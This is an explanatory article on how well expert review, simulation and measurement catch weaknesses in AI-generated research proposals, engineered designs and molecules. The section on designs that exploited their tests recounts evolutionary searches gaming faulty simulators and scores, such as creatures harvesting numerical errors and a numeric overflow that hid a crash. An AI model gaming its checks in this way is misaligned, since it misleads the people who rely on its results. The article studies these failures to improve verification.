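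How a reviewer should treat a disagreement with the AI depends on how accurate the AI is. If an expert gets 5% of such calculations wrong, and those errors are unrelated to the AI's, then Astra, which got 2% wrong, would be right in about 71% of their disagreements. GLM 5.3, a weaker model that solved 21 of the 50 problems, would be right in only about 3% of its disagreements with that expert. Rejecting every answer that differed from the expert's own would therefore work well for GLM's calculations but badly for Astra's.

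## Research proposals scored by experts before and after the work was done

A research idea has to be tried before anyone knows whether it works. Two linked studies from Stanford University measured how well experts judge ideas in advance. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, scored written proposals, and other researchers then carried out some of them.

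### Scoring the proposals

In the first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 NLP researchers each proposed a new way of prompting language models for one of seven topics, such as reducing social bias. For every human proposal, an AI system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied one on the same topic. The system looked up related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the remaining ideas, about 200 per topic, in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. For a third set of proposals, one of the researchers running the study picked the best AI ideas by hand.

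People and AI filled in the same template, and a language model rewrote every proposal in the same style. In a small test, experts trying to tell AI proposals from human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. The study's 79 reviewers then wrote 298 blind reviews, spending about half an hour on each, and scored the proposals from 1 to 10.

The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The human ideas scored slightly higher for feasibility, at 6.61 against 6.34, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The overall scores were close, at 4.85 for AI and 4.68 for humans, though the hand-picked AI ideas scored 5.34.

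The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Most writers thought of their idea after joining the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, also notes that the AI generated many candidates while each person contributed one idea. The study therefore compared AI ideas picked from about 200 candidates with fairly ordinary human ideas.

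There were already signs that the scores were weak evidence of quality. Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to identify the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and the other half agreed with that sorting only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers of full papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, agreed 66.0% of the time by the same measure. Reviewers' overall scores also correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) but hardly at all with their scores for feasibility (0.10).

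### After a hundred hours of work

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without knowing whether it came from a person or an AI. They had three months and worked an average of 103 hours. They could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the method. Each submitted code and a four-page paper, and 58 reviewers wrote 181 blind reviews of the results using a form much like the first one.

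| Measure (1–10) | Human ideas, before | After | AI ideas, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores on all four, but those differences were not significant when each project counted once. The study is therefore better evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas than that the AI ideas were worse.

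Poorer workmanship is unlikely to explain the result. The people who carried out the AI ideas spent less time on them (94 hours against 113), but reviewers gave both groups nearly the same marks for code quality and for keeping to the original idea.

Some of the fall is probably regression to the mean. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the average for all 49 of the system's top-ranked ideas was 5.48. The human ideas had scored 4.83, a little below their group's average of 5.10. If the first scores differed from those averages only by chance, new reviewers would have scored both groups close to the averages. Regression would then account for 0.79 points of the 1.83-point difference between the two falls. It would also account for about half of the difference in overall scores and a tenth of the difference in novelty. These are upper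 limits, so a real gap remains.

How the AI system chose its ideas may explain much of the rest. Its ranking method had been good at predicting which of two conference submissions reviewers had accepted. Using it to pick the top few of 200 ideas favours those that look good to a reviewer, whether or not they work.

A proposal's first score also did little to predict how the project would turn out. Overall scores before and after the work was done had a correlation of −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. For effectiveness scores, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.02. With so few projects, a moderate correlation is still possible (the 95% confidence interval around 0.17 runs from about −0.25 to 0.54). But if the true correlation were 0.16, a funder who funded only the top-scoring quarter of proposals would raise the average score of finished projects by about a fifth of a standard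 deviation.

### What the reviewers could not see

One AI proposal, "Differential Confidence Mapping", addressed the high confidence that language models often state in wrong answers. The method would repeatedly ask a model which of two questions it was more confident of answering correctly, build a map from the replies, and use it to correct the model's confidence on new questions. Reviewers of the proposal gave it 6.0 for excitement and 5.0 for expected effectiveness.

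The researcher who built the map compared it with a statistical rescaling of the model's stated confidence, a much simpler method. At the map's best setting, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.006 with the map and 0.004 with the rescaling. Accuracy was 81.4% with both. When the model could skip low-confidence questions, the map scored 0.8 against 0.5 for the rescaling, but its score fell to 0.6 with a slightly different setting. Overall, the map gained almost nothing over the rescaling. Reviewers of the finished project raised its novelty score to 6.3 but gave it 2.3 for effectiveness.

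The researcher credits an AI with the idea in the acknowledgements of the published copy. If the reviewers saw that version, they were not blind to the source of this project.

Another AI proposal, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's output. One reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who received the idea replaced the human raters with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the project for having no manual evaluation. Researchers dropped planned human studies in this way from six of the 24 AI ideas and from none of the human ideas. Leaving those six out did not change the results.

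These two failures call for different remedies. Nobody could have predicted the map's results from the proposal without running an experiment, but a reviewer could have estimated the cost of hiring native speakers in several languages. A third AI proposal relied on a dataset that does not exist, which a quick search could have revealed.

### Telling reviewers to look for copying

Reviewers can also find false claims of novelty in a written proposal, if they look for them. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 NLP experts to search for the sources of 50 AI-generated research documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents with the code from the first Stanford study. Another four were examples published in that study, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers.

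The experts scored each document from 1 (completely novel) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method in one or two earlier papers). Gupta and Pruthi counted a 4 or 5 as plagiarism and asked the earlier papers' authors to confirm it. The authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The total was 18 (36%) including cases where the authors could not be reached.

Two of the four examples from the Stanford study were among the confirmed cases. The Stanford reviewers had not noticed that one of them, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", matched a 2023 paper step by step with the terms renamed. For example, it called the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph".

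Those reviewers had worked under ordinary conditions. They received a mixture of human and AI proposals, had no particular reason to suspect copying, and had to judge feasibility, excitement and effectiveness as well as novelty. Of their 298 reviews, 80 linked to earlier papers, so they did check the literature to some extent. Gupta and Pruthi instead told their experts that the study's hypothesis was that the documents contained plagiarism, and asked them to concentrate on strong cases and read mainly the proposed method. The instructions also described the correct mindset, which began: "I am suspicious of LLMs being able to generate novel research."

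Instructions like these should raise the catch rate, but they may also make people quicker to call something a copy. The source authors lowered four of the experts' scores by two points or more, which suggests that this happened. Their confirmation is a useful check, although they may also be inclined to see their own work in someone else's. The larger gap is that all 50 documents came from AI, so the study gives no false rejection rate and doesn't show how many human proposals the same experts would have flagged. The catch rate is also unknown.

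Automated checks were a poor substitute for an expert who suspected copying. The Stanford system's own check for copying removed about 1% of proposals. Gupta and Pruthi tested similar checks on 480 proposals they had made by disguising real papers. GPT-4o recognised 89% of the copies when it was given the source paper and 68.5% when it had to search for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 89% and 51% in the same two tests. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 it received. So finding the source paper was harder than recognising the match, and someone who knows the field well may already have read that paper.

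Copying may also explain part of the drop in the AI ideas' novelty scores after the projects were carried out. Researchers have to describe related work when they write up a project, and this can lead reviewers to the work that was copied.

### Comparing judgment with measured results

Reviewers in the Stanford follow-up saw experimental results, but their final scores were still opinions. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) checked predictions against the results themselves. They took pairs of methods from published papers and asked which had performed better on a set of standard tests. For each of 45 pairs on NLP topics, five experts made predictions, taking about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance.

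With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, and Wen and colleagues describe this set of pairs as challenging. Each expert agreed with the majority 75% of the time on average, compared with the 69% expected from five people flipping coins, so the experts had little shared judgment to pool. A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs was right on 64.4% of the same questions. It was also right 63.6% of the time on projects from the Stanford follow-up, so proposals seem to contain some information about success that experts fail to use.

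All these results come from small projects in one field. Si and colleagues limited the ideas to prompting so that one person could finish a project in three months without expensive computers. Experts may judge larger projects better because they have more information, or worse because there are more ways to be wrong. Chemists also judge on paper when they choose which AI-designed molecules to synthesise, but a laboratory measurement then tests their judgement.

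Each idea also had only one person to carry it out, and the result can depend heavily on who does the work. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), language models wrote and ran the code for AI-generated ideas. On one task, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran successfully when the same model did the coding, but only 42% did when GPT-5 did it. A good idea can fail because it was carried out badly, which would weaken the link between first and final scores even if the reviewers had judged the idea correctly.

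### Newer models and other sciences

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so the Stanford scores are weak evidence of how good current AI's ideas are. No published study seems to have used 2026 models, or looked at another science, and had experts score ideas both before and after other people carried them out.

The partial repeats suggest that the original pattern may persist. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran the Stanford idea generator on two newer models, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2. With GPT-5.4, the generator scored highest of five methods for originality (7.16 out of 10) and lowest for feasibility (4.37), though a single plain prompt scored almost as low for feasibility. But AI judges gave these scores, and their originality ratings correlated at only 0.36 to 0.38 with those of the Stanford experts.

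In Chen, Zhao and colleagues' *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 blind comparisons between AI-generated ideas. Ideas from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ranked highest. The experts judged novelty without looking up other papers, so a well-disguised copy of existing work could have won. In Chen, Pradhan and colleagues' *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), human reviewers found no significant difference in quality between proposals that student teams wrote with and without AI, while GPT-4.1 judged the ones written with AI to be better. Nobody carried out the ideas in either study.

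The largest study outside computing, Bao, Wu and colleagues' *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), asked 5,259 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences to rate AI hypotheses about puzzles from their own papers. Their willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended more on how likely they thought it was to be true than on its novelty. The NLP reviewers' overall scores, by contrast, rose with novelty and excitement. The two groups were also asked different questions, and a scientist deciding what to work on next has more reason to care about failure than a reviewer giving a score. Bao and colleagues did not test the hypotheses, so it is unknown whether the more cautious scientists were better at picking the true ones.

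## Designs checked by simulation and measurement: simulator exploits, antennas and radio chips

Engineers rarely have to judge a design from a written proposal alone, because they can simulate it first. But simulations have errors too, so reviewers have to decide how much to trust the results.

### When a finer mesh changes the answer

The result of a finite element analysis depends on the size of the elements. Suppose an engineer analyses the same bracket under the same load three times, halving the element size each time:

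| Element size | Computed peak stress | Result with a 200 MPa limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 180 MPa | Pass |
| 2 mm | 195 MPa | Pass |
| 1 mm | 201 MPa | Fail |

Large elements smooth out the stress around its peak, so here they underestimate it. The first halving adds 15 MPa and the second adds 6 MPa. If the error shrinks in proportion to the element size raised to some power p, called the convergence order, then

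p = ln(15/6) / ln 2 ≈ 1.32.

Each halving therefore divides the error by 2^1.32, or 2.5. The remaining error at 1 mm is 6 / (2.5 − 1) = 4 MPa, which puts the exact solution to the equations at about 205 MPa. With a limit of 203 MPa, the part would have passed on all three meshes even though the exact solution was over the limit.

Engineers often express this uncertainty as a grid convergence index. With three meshes, the usual method multiplies the estimated error by a safety factor of 1.25, which gives 5 MPa here, or 2.5% of the computed stress. The check takes a lot of computation because halving the element size in three dimensions produces eight times as many elements, so the 1 mm mesh has 64 times as many as the 4 mm mesh. Software that tests thousands of candidates has to limit the computation for each one, and using a coarse mesh is an obvious way to do that.

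At a perfectly sharp inner corner, the equations give an infinite stress, so the computed value keeps rising as the elements shrink. If successively finer meshes give 180, 216 and 259 MPa, the second increase is larger than the first, and the observed order of convergence, p, is negative. An engineer seeing this would suspect that the peak came from how the model was drawn, and would look more closely before rejecting the part.

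Mesh convergence is verification in the narrow sense, because it shows only that the calculation solves its equations accurately. If someone enters half the real load, the stress in a simple elastic part will still converge, but to half the correct value. A solver's residuals, which measure how far its equations are from balancing, are even weaker evidence. They can be tiny on all three meshes because each run solves the equations for its own mesh.

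### Why optimisation finds a model's errors

A surrogate model is much faster than even a coarse simulation. *Cross-scale Material-Structure Synergy for 2D Metamaterials*, a review of surfaces that control electromagnetic waves, describes neural networks that are trained on full simulations and then predict in milliseconds how a new layout will behave. The predictions contain errors, which matter more when an optimiser uses the predictions than when an engineer uses them to check a single design.

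Imagine a set of brackets that are all equally strong, and a surrogate that predicts their strength with random errors. The errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 5%. For one bracket chosen in advance, the expected error is zero. An optimiser, however, picks the bracket with the highest predicted strength, and that will be one the surrogate overrates. If the errors are independent and follow a normal curve, the expected overestimate grows with the number of candidates:

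| Candidates compared | Expected overestimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 16.2% |
| 10,000 | 19.3% |

The surrogate is equally accurate in every row, but a longer search has more chances to find a design for which the surrogate's prediction is badly wrong. In practice the brackets would also differ in true strength, so some of the winner's lead would be real. If true strength varies as much as the errors do, about half of the lead is real. The same effect probably occurred with the AI research proposals in the Stanford studies.

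Real searches differ from this example in two ways. Similar designs tend to share the same error, so 10,000 variations on one bracket contain fewer independent errors than assumed in the table. But an optimiser can also reach unusual shapes unlike any in the surrogate's training data, where the errors may be much larger than 5%.

The usual remedy is to run the best candidates through the full simulation. A second calculation is worth doing because it can change the result. The improvement in the redesigned stent described by Starostina and colleagues, for example, shrank in a more complete model. But the second calculation must be independent of the first. *Efficient Automatic Design of a 2D TMD FET*, which concerns a transistor made from an extremely thin semiconductor, started with 300 simulated samples, too few to train a model that turns a desired performance into a design. It added 30,000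 randomly generated designs, using a surrogate built from the original 300 to predict their performance. About 99% of the enlarged data set therefore consists of predictions, and comparing the new model with those predictions would not reveal any errors it had inherited from them.

### Designs that exploited their tests

Full simulations have faults too, and a search can exploit them in the same way. The best-known cases involve evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to a population of designs, keep the ones that score best, and repeat. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who had seen this happen. These anecdotes show that exploits occur but not how often, because researchers have little reason to report a simulator that worked.

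In one of the stories, virtual creatures evolved to swim. The simulator calculated their motion with Euler's method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each short time step. This worked well for ordinary motion, but errors built up when something moved quickly. The search produced creatures that twitched small body parts very fast and used the energy created by these errors to speed through the water.

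A weight bouncing on a spring shows where the energy comes from. With Euler's method, each time step multiplies the weight's energy by

1 + (ωΔt)²,

where Δt is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the weight oscillates. If ωΔt is 0.01, the weight gains about 6% in energy per bounce. If it bounces ten times faster, it gains about 87%. A real spring gains nothing, so someone who tested the simulator only with slow movements might never have noticed the fault.

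Another simulator saved computing time by using larger time steps for creatures with fewer cells, and evolution exposed cases that the larger steps handled badly. In a third story, an algorithm was supposed to design a system for stopping aircraft on a carrier deck. It found forces so large that they overflowed the program's number format and registered as zero, so the landing would have seemed perfectly gentle to anyone who looked only at the score.

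Lehman and colleagues point out that exploits like these are useful for debugging. Once programmers had fixed the swimming simulator, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. But these bugs were fairly easy to spot because the creatures moved impossibly fast. A mesh fault that made a bracket seem 10% stiffer would be harder to spot, because the result would be plausible.

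Testing on real hardware avoids the simulator's errors, but a design can still depend on incidental conditions of the test. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit evolved directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by software. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one using at most 100 cells and no clock. A computer loaded each candidate onto the chip, played it ten test tones and scored the output. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

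Thompson then froze the output of one cell after another to find out which ones mattered. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet freezing one of them seriously damaged performance. Thompson suspected that the cells were affecting their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, effects that a designer of ordinary digital logic would treat as irrelevant.

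The circuit worked across the 10 °C range of temperatures that occurred during the experiment. It made errors when Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and when cold evening air cooled it to 23.5 °C. Moving the design to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance there, but the drop suggested that a design evolved on one chip might not work on another. Thompson proposed scoring future circuits on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures.

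### Simulations set up by AI agents

In those cases, people wrote the simulation and an algorithm searched for designs. Language-model agents can now write the simulation too, including the mesh, the loads and the boundary conditions, which specify what happens at the edges of the model. If an agent gets one of these wrong, the simulation can still finish normally and give the wrong answer.

Early measures of success gave little weight to this possibility. *Foam-Agent* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) reported the percentage of cases that its agent managed to run in OpenFOAM, a widely used program for simulating fluids. *MetaOpenFOAM 2.0* (2025) used a finer scale from 0 to 7, on which a run that reaches its scheduled end scores 3 and a flawless result, which a person must judge, scores 7.

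Errors that stop a run or prevent it from starting are easier to deal with. In *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026), an agent fixed problems more easily when they produced clear error messages, as missing files and bad syntax did. *VFEAgent* (2026) attributes 45% of language models' failures in structural analysis to scripts written as if a simulation were a description instead of a process. Such a script might define a model correctly but never run it, which an engineer would notice because there would be no result.

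Wrong loads are harder to notice. Two models tested in *VFEAgent*, Qwen-3-Max and Grok-4, each scored 0.69 for boundary conditions but only 0.37 for loads. *EasyFoam* (2026) warns that "silent failures" can persist even when the solver stops normally and its residuals seem to have converged.

*Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of ChatCFD, another agent for OpenFOAM, on 315 cases. In that evaluation, 82.1% of runs executed and physical fidelity was 68.1%. If both figures are shares of the same cases, about 17% of the completed runs were physically wrong. This estimate is rough because the fidelity figure combines checks of conditions, physical models and flow features, so it may not be a simple count of correct runs.

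Qu and colleagues' own experiment tested whether anyone could check an agent's results. They gave the agent 30 OpenFOAM tasks on urban wind, such as finding how ground roughness affects airflow around buildings. On each task, it could earn up to 60 points for complete files, logs and raw data, and up to 40 for the accuracy of its numbers. A separate program typically scored the numbers by recalculating them from the agent's raw output and comparing them with a reference. The agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored at least 60 points on 28 tasks but earned credit for its numbers on only six.

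An agent can fail to earn numerical credit without getting the physics wrong. In one task the agent solved all three required cases but left the first case's raw wind speeds out of its list of evidence, so nobody could recalculate the main result. A reviewer in that position can't tell whether the simulation is sound, and has to ask for the missing data or redo the work.

Qu and colleagues then added a framework called WindPilot, which compares the agent's settings and files with the instructions and returns any problems before submission. The number of tasks with numerical credit rose from 6 to 17, while 13 tasks still earned none. WindPilot's automatic checks found 101 distinct errors, 62 of which were missing or unreadable files. By the final check, 97 of the 101 (96%) were gone, but this percentage excludes any errors the checks could not detect.

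Once a task had passed the automatic checks, a language model reviewed it. It approved the work in nine of 57 reviews, sent it back for repairs in 34 and found too little evidence in 14. At least some of these objections were useful. In one task, the reviewer flagged that the heat flow at the ground did not match the instructions, and the agent corrected it and reran all three cases. Each of the other objections would need an independent check to show whether it caught a real error or rejected sound work. The framework helped much less with the longest simulations of flow around buildings, where the average score rose only from 67.4 to 68.6.

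An agent can run the right check and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* describes tests using structural problems with a hidden flaw, including problems about a beam and a turbine disk. In 14 of 30 flawed problems, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ran the check that exposed the flaw but reached the wrong conclusion. Of the 24 flawed problems that both models answered, the newer Sonnet 5.5 correctly answered 19 that Sonnet 5 got wrong, and the reverse never happened.

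Asking another model to write the tests could help, though it may not be obvious which model to choose. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) compared models on writing finite element code and on writing tests that separate correct from incorrect code, and the two rankings differed.

All these figures measure how often agents make mistakes, not how often an engineer would notice them. *MarkovSim* (2026) tested a simulation agent on six problems and used another AI agent in place of the human engineer who reviews the work, so its results reflect review by an AI rather than a person. The substitution was sensible, because a person might already know the published answer and steer the agent towards it, and could not review three runs of the same problem independently.

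### NASA's evolved antenna

Simulation and measurement can also support a design that nobody fully understands. NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission consisted of three small satellites that studied Earth's magnetosphere. A contractor designed an antenna for them by conventional methods, while Lohn, Linden and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to design one made of bent wire (*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, 2003).

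At every angle between 40° and 80° from its axis, the antenna had to send and receive at least as strongly as one that radiates equally in all directions. It also had to reflect little of the signal back down the cable, as measured by the voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR), where 1 means no reflection. The VSWR limits were 1.2 for transmitting and 1.5 for receiving, or about 0.8% and 4% of the power reflected.

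Lohn and colleagues scored the candidates with NEC4, an established antenna simulator. Simulating the whole satellite would have been slow, so during the search they treated its surface as an infinite metal plane. They then analysed the resulting designs on a plane with the size and shape of the satellite's top.

They also guarded against designs that worked only in the simulator. The program that evolved the antenna they eventually favoured simulated each candidate several times, with small random changes to the angles and thickness of the wires, and kept the worst score, so a design could not succeed by relying on one exact set of dimensions. They also set the target for signal strength slightly above what the mission required, to allow for errors in the simulation.

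The result had an odd, organic shape that Lohn and colleagues thought an expert would probably not have produced. They built two of the evolved antennas and measured the favoured one in an echo-free chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. They say the test confirmed that it met every performance requirement, but the VSWR they measured was slightly above the limits. They blamed a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the antenna would pass once they corrected the mismatch.

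That explanation is plausible, and the excess would have wasted little power, since even a VSWR of 1.3 reflects only 1.7% of it. Still, the measured value did not meet the requirement, and only a prediction indicated that the antenna would. A strict reviewer would have asked for another measurement.

The first antenna never flew, because the mission moved to a lower orbit while the antenna was going through its flight tests. The satellites then also needed some signal between 0° and 40° from the antenna's axis. The evolved antenna suited the original requirement, but the symmetry of its four identical arms left a dead spot directly along the axis.

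Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe how people restricted the search to antennas with a single arm, which removed the dead spot. They also ruled out branching wires, which had been hard to build precisely, and rewarded even coverage in all directions because the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute. Within a month they had a new antenna, which passed its chamber test and launched with the mission on 22 March 2006.

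To make these corrections, the engineers needed to understand the orbit, how the antenna would be built and the effect of symmetry, but they didn't have to explain each bend in the wire. Knowing what the antenna was for helped them more than any insight into how its shape worked.

Linden and colleagues also compared the new antennas with the contractor's on a mock-up of the satellite. A pair of the contractor's antennas was 38% efficient, a pair with one of each type was 80% efficient, and a pair of evolved antennas was 93% efficient. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the contractor, who had aimed for a strong signal at wide angles under the original specification. The team also reports that laboratory results matched the simulation well for another evolved antenna, intended for a communications satellite.

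### Princeton's radio chips

The radio chips designed at Princeton University look even stranger. Radio chips contain small metal structures that guide high-frequency signals, and the shape of each structure determines how it behaves. Engineers usually start with a familiar structure and adjust it, according to *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, an earlier paper from the Princeton group. The group, led by Kaushik Sengupta, instead starts from the required performance and has software work backwards to a layout. Toohey (2026), in *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, compares the results to QR codes.

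A chip layout can be a grid of tiny squares that are either metal or empty. Even a 16 by 16 grid allows 2^256 layouts, or about 10^77, far too many to simulate more than a minute fraction of them. *Survival of the Fastest* (2026), a Princeton thesis on chips of this kind, describes full electromagnetic simulation as too slow for repeated use during design and instead pairs an evolutionary search with a surrogate model.

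Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) used deep learning to predict how metal structures of almost any shape would behave, which let them produce designs in minutes. They designed the structures together with the amplifier circuits that would use them, and had chips made and measured. Princeton University (2025) says the group's layouts are often counterintuitive but outperform traditional chips.

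A chip could outperform every conventional amplifier and still fall well short of its own simulation. For someone reviewing the next design, the gap between prediction and measurement is more useful than the comparison with conventional amplifiers, because it shows how much to trust a simulation before paying to have a chip made. This gap is especially important here because the surrogate was trained on simulations. It can be no more reliable than they are, and only measuring a chip can reveal an error that both share.

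Sengupta has said that the software still makes mistakes that human designers have to correct. They can do this without understanding why a pattern of squares works, by running it through a full simulation that does not depend on the surrogate. But if a chip fails, they can't see which square to change, whereas with a conventional structure a designer often knows which dimension controls which frequency.

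Language-model agents have started to run the chip industry's simulators. *TACS-RF* (Nagulu, 2026) describes how an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 designed most of the parts of a 240–251 GHz transmitter with some human involvement. The transmitter's output is 5.1 to 6.3 dBm, or about 3 to 4 milliwatts. These figures appear to come from detailed simulations that include stray electrical effects in the layout. If so, the transmitter has been checked only in simulation, like the GE brackets before they were printed and tested.

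### What a measurement leaves open

A successful test shows that one object worked under the conditions of the test. It says less about other copies of the same design. If n randomly chosen units all pass, the 95% upper limit on the share of faulty units is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This limit is 95% after one success and 26% after ten, and it takes 59 successes in a row to bring it down to 5%. Thompson's proposal to use ten chips would therefore have been a large improvement on one, but would not have shown that a design worked on nearly every chip of that type.

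Engineers need fewer tests if they know how units vary. The ST5 simulations randomly changed wire angles and thickness for this purpose, but they covered only the variations that someone had thought to include. Lohn and colleagues admitted that their first antenna was slightly difficult to make without automated equipment. A carefully built prototype may also be better than later units.

Rare loads are a separate problem. Suppose a bracket has a 1% chance each year of meeting an unusually violent gust. It has about an 18% chance of meeting at least one over 20 years, but only about a 0.02% chance during a week-long trial, so a trial under normal conditions will almost certainly miss this load. Engineers have to apply it deliberately, which they can do only if somebody has identified it as one to test.

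Ageing can turn a small error in a simulation into a large one. Metal parts can crack after many cycles of a load that they would easily survive once. Over a certain range, engineers often describe this with

N = Cσ^(−m),

where N is the number of cycles before failure, σ is the stress in each cycle, and C and m are constants for the material. Suppose m is 5 and the bracket from the mesh example carries its load repeatedly. The coarsest mesh gave a stress of 180 MPa instead of 205, an error of about 12%. The predicted life would be (205/180)^5, or about 1.9 times too long. A full fatigue test could reveal the mistake but might take months. ST5 was planned to last only three months, so its antenna faced much less of this uncertainty than an aircraft bracket does.

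Experts can also misinterpret measurements, as they did in a dispute over new materials made by a robotic laboratory. With the ST5 antenna, the engineers measured a VSWR above the limit and had to decide whether the antenna or the equipment was at fault. They blamed the equipment and so risked accepting a flawed antenna, though blaming the antenna might have led them to reject a sound design.

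## AI-designed molecules and proteins: expert selection against laboratory results

Software for designing drugs and proteins can produce millions of candidates, but a laboratory may have the money to make only a few dozen. Laboratories use expert judgment and computed scores to choose which candidates to test. The results show how good the chosen candidates were but provide no direct evidence about the rest.

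### How far medicinal chemists agree

Medicinal chemists decide which molecules a drug project should make next. Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012), in *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, asked 19 of them to mark the fragments they would be willing to develop from eight batches of 500. Fragments are small molecules that chemists build up into drugs.

Individual chemists accepted between 7% and 97% of fragments, with an average of 45%. Those who said they picked only the best fragments accepted 13% on average, and those who said they removed only the worst accepted 61%.

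Kutchukian and colleagues measured agreement with a similarity score from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical choices. Pairs of chemists averaged 0.28. Two people who each picked the same share of fragments at random would score about 0.33, and two who picked 13% and 61% at random would score about 0.23, so the chemists overlapped little more than chance would predict. They were more consistent with themselves, averaging 0.52 against their own earlier choices on 227 fragments that appeared in more than one batch. A chemist who accepts 45% of fragments and has that score would repeat about 69% of decisions, compared with about 50% by chance.

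At least three-quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the fragments, rejecting 7% and accepting 1%. Kutchukian and colleagues conclude that chemists share a sense of what is bad more than of what is good. But the difference may mostly reflect the average acceptance rate. On average, 45% of the chemists accepted a fragment, which is 20 points above the threshold for agreed rejection (25% acceptance) and 30 points below the threshold for agreed acceptance (75%). If acceptance rates followed a bell curve around 45%, and 7% of fragments met the threshold for rejection, only 1% to 2% would meet the one for acceptance.

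The chemists were also poor at explaining their choices. They reported using about eight properties of a molecule on average, but statistical models could predict most chemists' choices fairly well from one or two. One chemist's choices depended mainly on fragment size, which that chemist had not listed. The reason a chemist gives for rejecting an AI's molecule may therefore not be the real one. Using few properties isn't necessarily a fault, since simple rules sometimes predict better than complicated ones.

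A later experiment removed the differences in strictness by making chemists choose between two molecules. Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, collected more than 5,000 such choices from 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis. They measured agreement in two preliminary rounds, with nine and 14 chemists, using the statistic kappa:

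κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement between chemists was κ = 0.40 in one round and 0.32 in the other. If chance agreement is 50%, as it should be for two equally popular options, two chemists chose the same molecule about 70% and 66% of the time. When chemists saw a pair again, agreement with their own earlier choices was κ = 0.60 and 0.59, or about 80% on the same assumption. The paper also reports self-agreement percentages that average about 90%, which would fit these κ values only if chance agreement were 75%. Under either assumption, chemists agreed with themselves more than with each other.

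Neither study tested the molecules, so neither shows which chemists were right. Several different molecules can lead to a drug for the same disease, and a chemist may sensibly choose one they know how to improve. Agreement also depends on what chemists are asked to judge. Kutchukian and colleagues cite earlier work in which one chemist's scores accounted for 50% to 84% of the variation in another's for how hard a molecule would be to make, but 40% to 56% for how much it resembled a drug.

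Choung and colleagues then trained a model on the chemists' choices. Given a new pair, it predicted the chemists' preference moderately well (0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They also used it to steer a molecule generator towards designs that chemists would like. A company could use such a model to filter millions of molecules, but the filter would reproduce the chemists' mistakes along with their knowledge.

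### Whether chemists accept a machine's proposals

In a test at the drug company GSK, which Bush and colleagues published in 2020, chemists judged molecules from three generators alongside human designs. *Accelerating discovery of bioactive ligands with pharmacophore-informed generative models* reports that one of the generators, a deep learning system called RG2Smi, did poorly both at matching the chemists' own designs and at producing designs they would accept.

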